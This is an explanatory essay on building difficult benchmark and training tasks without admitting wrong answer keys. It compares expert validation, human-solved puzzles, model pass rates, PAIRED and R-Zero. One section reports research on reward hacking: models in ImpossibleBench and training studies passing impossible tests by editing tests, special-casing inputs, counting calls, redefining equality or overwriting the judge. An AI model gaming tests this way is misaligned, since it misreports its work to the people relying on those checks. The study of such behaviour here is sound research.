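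None of these reinforcement-learning experiments compares tasks selected by a failure requirement, including those with wrong keys, with tasks from the same authors that it didn't select. There is some evidence for older training methods. For example, Kaushik and colleagues found in a randomized study that keeping only the questions that fooled BERT lowered a model's score on an existing question set. But those methods teach the keyed answer directly, so every wrong key affects training. The closest evidence in reinforcement learning is from Zhu and Kang, who also used problems that the model had got wrong. However, their wrong labels were the model's own answers, which a failure requirement would have rejected.

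A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could take a collection with known wrong keys, such as the BIRD tasks, keep the items that a model fails, and train on them. For comparison, they could train separately on the same number of randomly chosen items, then repeat both runs with corrected keys.

### Tasks that no honest attempt can pass

A programming task can be impossible because its tests contradict its instructions. Honest solutions always fail such a task, so it meets any requirement that models fail at it. But a model may still pass by gaming the tests, and in training that is the only way to earn a reward.

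Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) deliberately created such tasks in *ImpossibleBench* to measure how often models do this. They had a language model alter the tests in two programming benchmarks. In some tasks it changed one expected result, so that a function that should return 2 had to return 3. In others it added a second test that demanded a different result from the same input. For the tasks from SWE-bench, which come from real software projects, they confirmed that the original correct solution now failed. They counted any pass as cheating.

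The models could read and edit the tests, had up to ten submissions, and had instructions to stop and explain if a test was flawed. GPT-5 still passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed result and 54% of those with contradictory tests. o3 passed 49% of the contradictory tasks, and Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50%. The models cheated much less on short, self-contained problems, where GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of those with one changed result. These models are all from 2025, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

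Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised the test and returned the output needed to pass, or that counted the calls to a function so it could return a different result for the same input the second time. A few redefined equality so that every comparison succeeded.

On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% under the strictest one. When models could flag a task for human attention and stop, GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but the option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but also somewhat lowered performance on the ordinary tasks.

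*ImpossibleBench* tested finished models and did not train any, but the update formula can be used to calculate how training on such tasks would reward each attempt. If one attempt in 16 games the tests, it would get +3.87 and each of the 15 honest attempts would get −0.26. If 54% of attempts game the tests, each of those would get +0.92 and each honest attempt would get −1.08. An attempt that stops and correctly reports the contradiction would get the same penalty as any other failure.

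Checking that the reference solution passes the tests, as Abundant AI does, would catch the tasks in *ImpossibleBench*, but not the SWE-bench Verified task whose tests require the name `get_annotation` without the task stating it. The reference solution already uses that name, so it passes. A model that finds the tests can copy the name from them.

### What rewarded gaming does to a model

Several experiments in Gupta and Joshi's survey let models find a loophole during training. The results depend mainly on whether the model discovers the loophole and can exploit it repeatedly. In an experiment by Egashira and colleagues, the checker for simple arithmetic tasks accepted any answer that contained a certain keyword. Accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker. When another loophole worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it.

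Wu and Tang let Phi-4-mini, a small model, overwrite the program that judged its code. Its early attempts to cheat failed and became rarer, but then it found a method that worked. By the end it cheated 99.9% of the time and solved 1.2% of the problems. Gupta and Joshi report that this return to cheating was most likely when rewards for honest solutions were scarce. This suggests that impossible tasks, which offer no such rewards, may be especially likely to encourage cheating.

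A small amount of cheating in earlier training data can also spread during reinforcement learning. Khalifa and colleagues first trained six models on worked examples, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of the six, both Qwen models, began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. The other four cheated little or not at all. When models skipped the worked examples, two of eight learned to cheat.

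Loopholes don't always lead to this. In a study by Zhang, weak tests let some wrong programs pass. This raised the training reward by 8.4 points but hardly changed accuracy on separate problems, and the undeserved rewards didn't become more common over 800 steps. The models in these experiments were small, and most of the cheating experiments offered a loophole throughout training. A few impossible tasks among thousands of sound ones might have a much smaller effect.

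Developers have reported similar behaviour in large models, but they rarely identify its cause. In the system card it published with Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026, Anthropic reports that the model consistently used explicitly prohibited solutions in two parts of a test about speeding up code. The company had seen the same behaviour in Claude Opus 4.5. This is consistent with training that rewarded gaming, but it doesn't show that impossible training tasks were the cause. According to *Claude Opus 4.6*, an unofficial summary, the same system card introduced a coding test of impossible tasks, so Anthropic at least looks for the behaviour.

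A frontier model has also reportedly been trained on a wrong answer key. *Claude Opus 4.6 is Smarter — and Harder to Monitor*, an unofficial video by Claudius Papirus about the system card, describes a maths problem for which training had supplied an incorrect answer. The model works out 24 but writes 48, notices the conflict, and then does the same again. Anthropic calls this answer thrashing. *Answer Thrashing*, another unofficial summary, reports that it occurred in about 0.01% of transcripts and was about 70% rarer in a later model, Claude Mythos Preview.

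If the model learned the wrong answer, 48, through reinforcement learning, it must have produced 48 at least once before the key could reward it. The model could still find the right answer, so training seems to have taught it a wrong response to this one problem rather than a wrong method.

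## How can authors ask for difficult tasks without collecting errors?

A project can ask for difficult tasks and still get sound ones if it treats a model's failure as a sign of difficulty only when there is separate evidence that the task can be solved. A model can fail because the question is hard or because the answer key is wrong, and the failure alone doesn't show which. If someone who hasn't seen the key reaches the answer it gives, the key is much less likely to be wrong, and the model's failure is then good evidence that the task is difficult.

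### A second expert who hasn't seen the key

According to Land and Bikel, GPQA Diamond includes only expert-written science questions from GPQA that two independent expert validators both answered correctly.

The benefit depends on how often the second expert solves a valid question and how often they match a wrong key. In the earlier example, a model with 90% accuracy left 95 valid questions and 50 with wrong keys. The table shows what remains of those 145 if the project keeps only questions where the second expert's answer matches the key.

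| Second solver | Valid questions kept | Wrong keys kept | Share with wrong keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 50 | 34.5% |
| One expert who solves 60% of valid questions and matches 5% of wrong keys | 57 | 2.5 | 4.2% |
| One expert who solves 20% and matches 5% | 19 | 2.5 | 11.6% |
| One expert who solves 60% and matches 20% | 57 | 10 | 14.9% |
| Two independent experts who each solve 60% and match 5% | 34 | 0.1 | 0.4% |

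One good expert reduces the share of wrong keys from over a third to just under 5%, about what it was before the model check. The project also loses 38 valid questions that the expert couldn't solve, though it could send those to someone else before discarding them.

An expert's agreement with the key is weaker evidence when questions are harder. If the expert solves only a fifth of the valid questions, 11.6% of the remaining questions have wrong keys, because more of the matches are accidental. An expert from the author's own research group may also share the author's habits, such as an unstated convention, and so match more of the wrong keys, so it's worth some effort to find a solver from elsewhere. Multiple-choice questions need extra care, because a lucky guess can match a wrong key.

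A buyer can write the author's contract to pay only if the model fails and a second expert succeeds. Suppose an author deletes a convention from a question, so that the model is certain to fail and half of all experts misread it. The deletion would guarantee payment if the contract required only that the model fail, but requiring the second expert to succeed halves the author's chance of being paid. This makes honest ways of increasing the difficulty more attractive by comparison.

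Solving a problem independently to check its answer takes as long as the problem takes. Problems whose answers are hard to find but quick to check therefore make good difficult tasks. A reviewer can substitute a proposed solution into an equation in a minute, even if the author took a week to find it. This confirms that the answer satisfies the equation, but the reviewer still has to check whether it is the only solution.

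### Puzzles that people have already solved

For tasks that need no special knowledge, members of the public can supply the evidence. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (*ARC-AGI-2*, 2025) tested candidate puzzles on 407 people over 515 sessions. They deliberately prepared more puzzles than they needed, and a puzzle advanced only if at least two people, working separately, solved at least one of its test grids within their first two attempts.

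Two to ten people tried each puzzle in the final set, and at least two solved it. No model that Chollet and colleagues listed in May 2025 scored above 3%. Since people solved every puzzle, the models can't have failed because the puzzles were impossible. Wrong answer keys are also very unlikely, because a solver must produce a whole grid of up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours, and two people would hardly ever match an author's wrong grid by chance.

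Participants earned $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each puzzle they solved. The base pay was about $32 to $42 for each of the 1,848 test grids that people tried, many of which never reached the final set. That is much less than the cost of the 40 hours of expert work behind an average CritPt challenge.

Requiring at least two people to solve each puzzle gives less protection against ambiguity. If only 20% of people see the rule that the author intended, there is still a 62% chance that at least two out of ten will solve the puzzle. The others may have found a different rule that fits the examples equally well. Most ARC-AGI-2 puzzles were probably solved by far more people than the minimum, since people succeeded on 75% of attempts on average, but a project that uses this check should look at the full success rate and at the answers that didn't match the key.

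Requiring a minimum number of solvers also removes some valid tasks. *H-ARC* (2024) tested the first ARC collection on about ten people per puzzle and reports that 98.8% of the puzzles had at least one solver and over 90% had at least three. Raising the minimum from one solver to three would therefore have removed up to 9% of the collection, all puzzles that somebody had solved.

These losses can be systematic. *ARCANA* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning by analogy, had 8 tasks out of 200 that fewer than two people solved. One of the eight draws on Kepler's second law, by which a line from the Sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. Only one of the six people who tried it knew the law, and that person solved it. *ARCANA* kept all eight tasks because removing them would have narrowed the benchmark to what most people happen to know.

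Ten people try each of ARC-AGI-3's interactive game-like environments, and if fewer than two complete every level on first sight, the environment goes back to its developer for repair (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). Reviewers watch replays to find the level where people got stuck, which often has unclear mechanics or an unplanned jump in difficulty.

### Successes by the model itself

A model can also provide evidence that a task is solvable. If it reaches the author's answer in two of eight attempts, and the answer is hard to guess, the answer key is probably right and the task is still difficult. A minimum pass rate therefore helps screen out wrong keys, as well as keeping training groups informative.

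Suppose authors submit 950 valid, difficult items and 50 items with wrong keys. A model solves the valid items on 20% of its attempts and matches the wrong keys on 5%. The project gives the model eight attempts at each item.

| What the project accepts | Valid items kept | Wrong keys kept | Share with wrong keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight failures | 159 | 33 | 17% |
| One to six successes | 791 | 17 | 2.1% |
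| Two to six successes | 472 | 3 | 0.6% |

Requiring at least one success, rather than eight failures, keeps five times as many valid items and half as many wrong answer keys. Requiring a second success removes most of the remaining wrong keys, but also about 40% of the remaining valid items.

These rules work only for wrong keys that the model rarely matches. A wrong key that the model matches half the time passes even the strictest rule in 93% of cases, and such keys do the most harm in training, as the previous section explained. Requiring a pass rate above zero is an easy first check, but somebody still has to look at the keys.

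A further problem for benchmark builders is that a minimum pass rate rules out any task that current models can't do at all. They can partly get around this by giving models many more attempts, or by accepting a success from any model, including a slower and more expensive one. If every model still fails, the evidence has to come from people or from a direct check of the answer.

### When a program writes the tasks

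Researchers who train programs to invent tasks met the same problem years ago, in a purer form. A program has no standard for a good puzzle apart from its reward, so it produces whatever earns that reward.

In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) trained a generator program to build mazes for another program to solve. When the generator was rewarded only for the solver's failure, it had an incentive to wall off the goal, because no solver could then reach it.

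Their remedy, PAIRED, adds a second solver. The generator's reward becomes the second solver's score minus the first one's:

reward = score of the second solver − score of the first solver

The generator gets no reward for an impossible maze, because both solvers score zero, and little for one that is too easy, because both do well. It gets the most for mazes that the second solver can finish and the first can't. If solvers score more for finishing in fewer steps, the generator's best choice is the easiest maze that the first solver still fails, so the difficulty rises gradually as that solver improves. In practice, Dennis and colleagues let both solvers try each maze several times and compared the second solver's best score with the first one's average.

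Dennis and colleagues then tested the trained solvers on new mazes designed by a person. PAIRED's solver completed a labyrinth in 40% of trials and a harder maze in 18%. The solver whose generator was rewarded only for failure completed them in 10% and 0% of trials, and one trained on random layouts completed neither. In a second experiment, with a simulated one-legged robot, the program rewarded for failure could push on the robot's joints. Once they stopped limiting its strength, the robot's reward fell to zero for the rest of training.

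In PAIRED, the simulator determines whether a solver reached the goal, so the second solver can't earn a false success even though it shares the generator's interests. Written questions lack this check, so a second solver allied with the author could repeat the author's wrong answer. The gap between two solvers is convincing only if the successful one worked independently.

*R-Zero* applies a related idea to language models. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, start with two copies of one model. The Challenger writes mathematics questions and the Solver answers each one ten times. Nobody supplies a key, so the Solver's most common answer serves as one. If p is the share of answers that match it, the Challenger's reward, before a deduction for repetitive questions, is

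1 − 2 × |p − ½|

The Challenger earns the full reward of 1 when five of the Solver's ten answers match, 0.6 when three or seven match, and nothing when all ten match. A question that leads the Solver to give ten different answers earns only 0.2, so the Challenger gains little by writing such questions. Huang and colleagues then train the Solver only on questions with three to seven matching answers. They point out that very low agreement often indicates an ambiguous or ill-posed question.

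This filter seems to help. Without it, the average score of a small Qwen model fell from 49.1 to 47.4 on mathematics tests and from 31.2 to 26.7 on general ones. (The paper's text describes the second drop as over 6 points, but its own figures give about 4.5.)

The Solver's attempts can agree on a wrong answer, though. A question that it gets right half the time earns the same reward as one on which it makes the same mistake half the time. According to VentureBeat, the accuracy of answer keys based on this agreement fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third, as the questions got harder. A stronger language model judged the accuracy, so the exact figures are uncertain.

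The Qwen model's mathematics score was still rising in the third round, when more than a third of its answer keys were wrong. It dropped from 49.1 to 46.5 after the fourth round. Smaller models peaked earlier. Worsening keys are one plausible cause, but other problems with training a model on its own output could also explain the scores.

Several 2026 projects build on *R-Zero*. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) keeps the same reward and filters the questions before training on them. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) adds a reward for questions on which several versions of the Solver disagree. This may find more useful questions, but solvers also disagree on ambiguous questions, so the reward could bring some ambiguous questions back. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), which studies models that use tools to answer questions about images, criticises the original reward on the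 grounds that a confused solver doesn't necessarily need a tool or learn to use one better.

*LongZero* (2026) describes an earlier system, Absolute Zero, in which the model proposes its own tasks and code execution verifies them, so the evidence comes from outside the model. A sound check doesn't guarantee better training, however. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, *R-Zero* had a higher mathematics average than Absolute Zero for all four models tested. This is hardly a fair test of the two kinds of answer key, since *R-Zero* practised on mathematics questions and Absolute Zero on tasks that a computer could run.

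### Disagreement as an alarm

If a strong model's answer differs from the key, the author should check the key. This adds little work, because the project has usually run the models already.

*Beyond Accuracy*, the study of statistics exams, manually reviewed a question if at most one of 15 models had matched its key. The review found two wrong keys, both in an exam that had only 25 multiple-choice questions and wasn't written to defeat models, so 8% of that exam's keys were wrong. The other flagged questions had other explanations, such as real difficulty or dependence on a result from an earlier question that the model hadn't seen.

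In a more extreme case, Land and Bikel audited nearly 21,000 items and found 27 on which all 108 general-purpose models disagreed with the key. They examined all 27 by hand. According to their notes, 22 had the wrong key and the other 5 were matters of taste, so none was a sound question that was too hard for every model.

All 27 items ask which response to a prompt is best, and 25 offer only two responses. For the prompt "How do you make escargot?", the official choice is a one-sentence summary of the recipe, and the rejected response is a full recipe with measurements and oven temperature. A builder who had kept only items that all the models failed would have kept exactly these 27.

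Unanimous failure is an unusually reliable sign of a wrong key when a question has only two options, because models that don't know the answer will guess, and some of the 108 will be right. It is much less suspicious on an open research problem, where a guess almost never works. A better warning sign for those questions is several models agreeing on one answer that differs from the key.

### How the Leipzig mathematicians used it

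*Benchmarks in Leipzig*, the mathematics collection described earlier, routinely included this kind of checking. Its difficulty requirement was mild, since it allowed questions that up to three of five models had already solved.

After a question passed, its contributor had to write out a full solution. Stump and colleagues report that in several cases this exposed a mistake and led to a new answer. Contributors could also read one another's questions and the models' replies, and further errors, some of them major, were fixed through the discussions that followed.

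After the workshop, a language model reviewed every submission and flagged 16 possible problems. The authors revised 12 questions, mostly in small ways, and removed 3. As stronger models attempted the questions, authors corrected four more answers. In three cases they adopted GPT-5.5 Pro's answer. In the fourth, both the author's answer and the model's were wrong, but the disagreement between them was still useful.

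About 7% of the submissions needed a new answer or had to be removed after their authors had finished with them, even though the authors were specialists who had already seen five models' replies.

The repeated attempts also produced evidence that the rest could be solved:

| Date in 2026 | Models and attempts per question | Solved by the best model | Never solved so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 May | Ten models, one attempt each | 44 | 41 |
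| 22 May | Three models, 20 attempts each | 75 | 16 |
| 2 June | Two slower, more powerful models, three attempts each | 88 | 2 |
| 28 September | Seven newer models in nine configurations, one attempt each | 91 | 1 |

Within three weeks, models solved 39 of the 41 questions that none had solved at first. If the project had stopped after one attempt, it would have had no matching model answer as evidence for two-fifths of its keys. The original authors then reviewed the few questions that remained unsolved in June.

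Many attempts by a weaker model can solve questions that one attempt by a stronger model misses. In September, all nine configurations failed on the same four questions, but models from May had already solved two of them with 20 attempts each. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 19 questions in only one to three of its 20 attempts, and a single run would probably have missed most of those.

A match after 60 attempts is weaker evidence than a match after one, because more attempts give more chances to match by luck. The guidelines required answers that nobody could guess, but Stump and colleagues admit that several questions had only a few possible answers. The newer models tested in September may also have had help that the May models lacked, because the questions had been public since June and some of the research behind them had appeared in print.

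### Where to spend the reviewers' time

Wrong keys are concentrated among the items that models fail, which makes the failure requirement dangerous but also makes this kind of review efficient. Suppose a project keeps all 1,000 submissions from the earlier example, of which 50 have wrong keys, and a careful reviewer finds 80% of the wrong keys they look at. The project can review the items that a model missed or the same number of items chosen at random.

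| Model's accuracy on valid items | Items the model misses | Wrong keys found among those | Wrong keys found in as many random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 525 | 40 | 21 |
| 90% | 145 | 40 | 5.8 |
| 99% | 59.5 | 40 | 2.4 |

Reviewing the 145 items that the 90% model misses cuts the share of wrong keys in the whole collection from 5% to 1%. Reviewing 145 random items cuts it only to 4.4%. To find 40 wrong keys without the model's help, the reviewer would have to check all 1,000 items. Better models miss fewer items, so the review takes less work over time, while a plain failure requirement gets riskier.

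The difference matters even more if the project publishes the 145 missed items as a separate hard set. After the targeted review, 9.5% of them would still have wrong keys, compared with 32% after the random review.

Reviewing only the items that the model failed would miss any wrong keys that the model matched. If it matched 10 of the 50 wrong keys, the targeted review would find 32 of the other 40 and never look at those 10. Every correction would also be to an item that the model had failed, so corrections could raise its score but never lower it. Checking 100 of the 865 items that the model passed would find only about one of the hidden errors on average, but without such a check the project can't know whether they exist.

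### When all the models are wrong

The main objection to this approach is that models can agree and still be wrong. If a project deletes every item where the models' shared answer differs from the key, or changes the key to match that answer, it will also lose some of the most valuable questions a benchmark can have, the ones that expose a mistake all the models make.

In the extreme case, the project deletes every question the 90% model missed. This removes 50 questions with wrong keys and 95 valid ones, and leaves a benchmark on which that model scores 100%.

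Some evidence suggests that models share mistakes often enough to matter. Land and Bikel's method flagged six of the 165 GPQA Diamond questions it examined, even though two experts had answered each one correctly. On these questions, weaker models answered almost at random while stronger ones converged on the same wrong option. One asks which of several molecules has a particular kind of symmetry, and the strong models tended to choose triisopropyl borate over the keyed answer. Land and Bikel assumed that GPQA's keys were right and didn't check them, so some of the six keys may be wrong.

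*R-Zero* also shows the danger of replacing the answer key entirely with consensus, since over a third of its keys were wrong by the third round. Its consensus came from a single small model at the limit of its ability, which is a harsher test than asking several leading models. But leading models' answers aren't fully independent either. Land and Bikel warn that their 114 models amount to fewer than 114 independent opinions, even after leaving out models whose results were nearly identical to another's.

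The simplest safeguard is to change an answer key only for a reason that would convince someone who hadn't seen the models' answers, such as a wrong step in the author's solution or a calculation that anyone can repeat. One item in Land and Bikel's audit says that Marin and his neighbour Nancy each eat four apples a day and asks how many they eat in 30 days. The key is 150, but the correct answer is 2 × 4 × 30 = 240.

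Reviewers should also solve the question before they see the author's answer or the models' answer. If that would take too long, the project can show them both solutions without labels. The author should then have a chance to reply, because authors sometimes know something that the models and reviewers don't.

Sometimes a question is ambiguous and neither answer should be the key. Another item in the audit concerns a horse-drawn carriage that James hires for four hours, the first of them free. The first paid hour costs $15, "and each hour after that is twice the cost". The key is $75, which is correct if both later hours cost $30. Of 134 models, 107 answered $105, which is correct if the price doubles every hour. Changing the key to $105 would match the consensus but leave the question ambiguous, while rewriting the sentence would remove the ambiguity.

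If a dispute remains open, the project can keep the question, mark it as disputed, and report scores with and without the disputed questions. Removing a question that two people have solved independently should require stronger evidence. If models agree on an answer that differs from the key, the project should recheck the question, but remove it only after finding a specific error.
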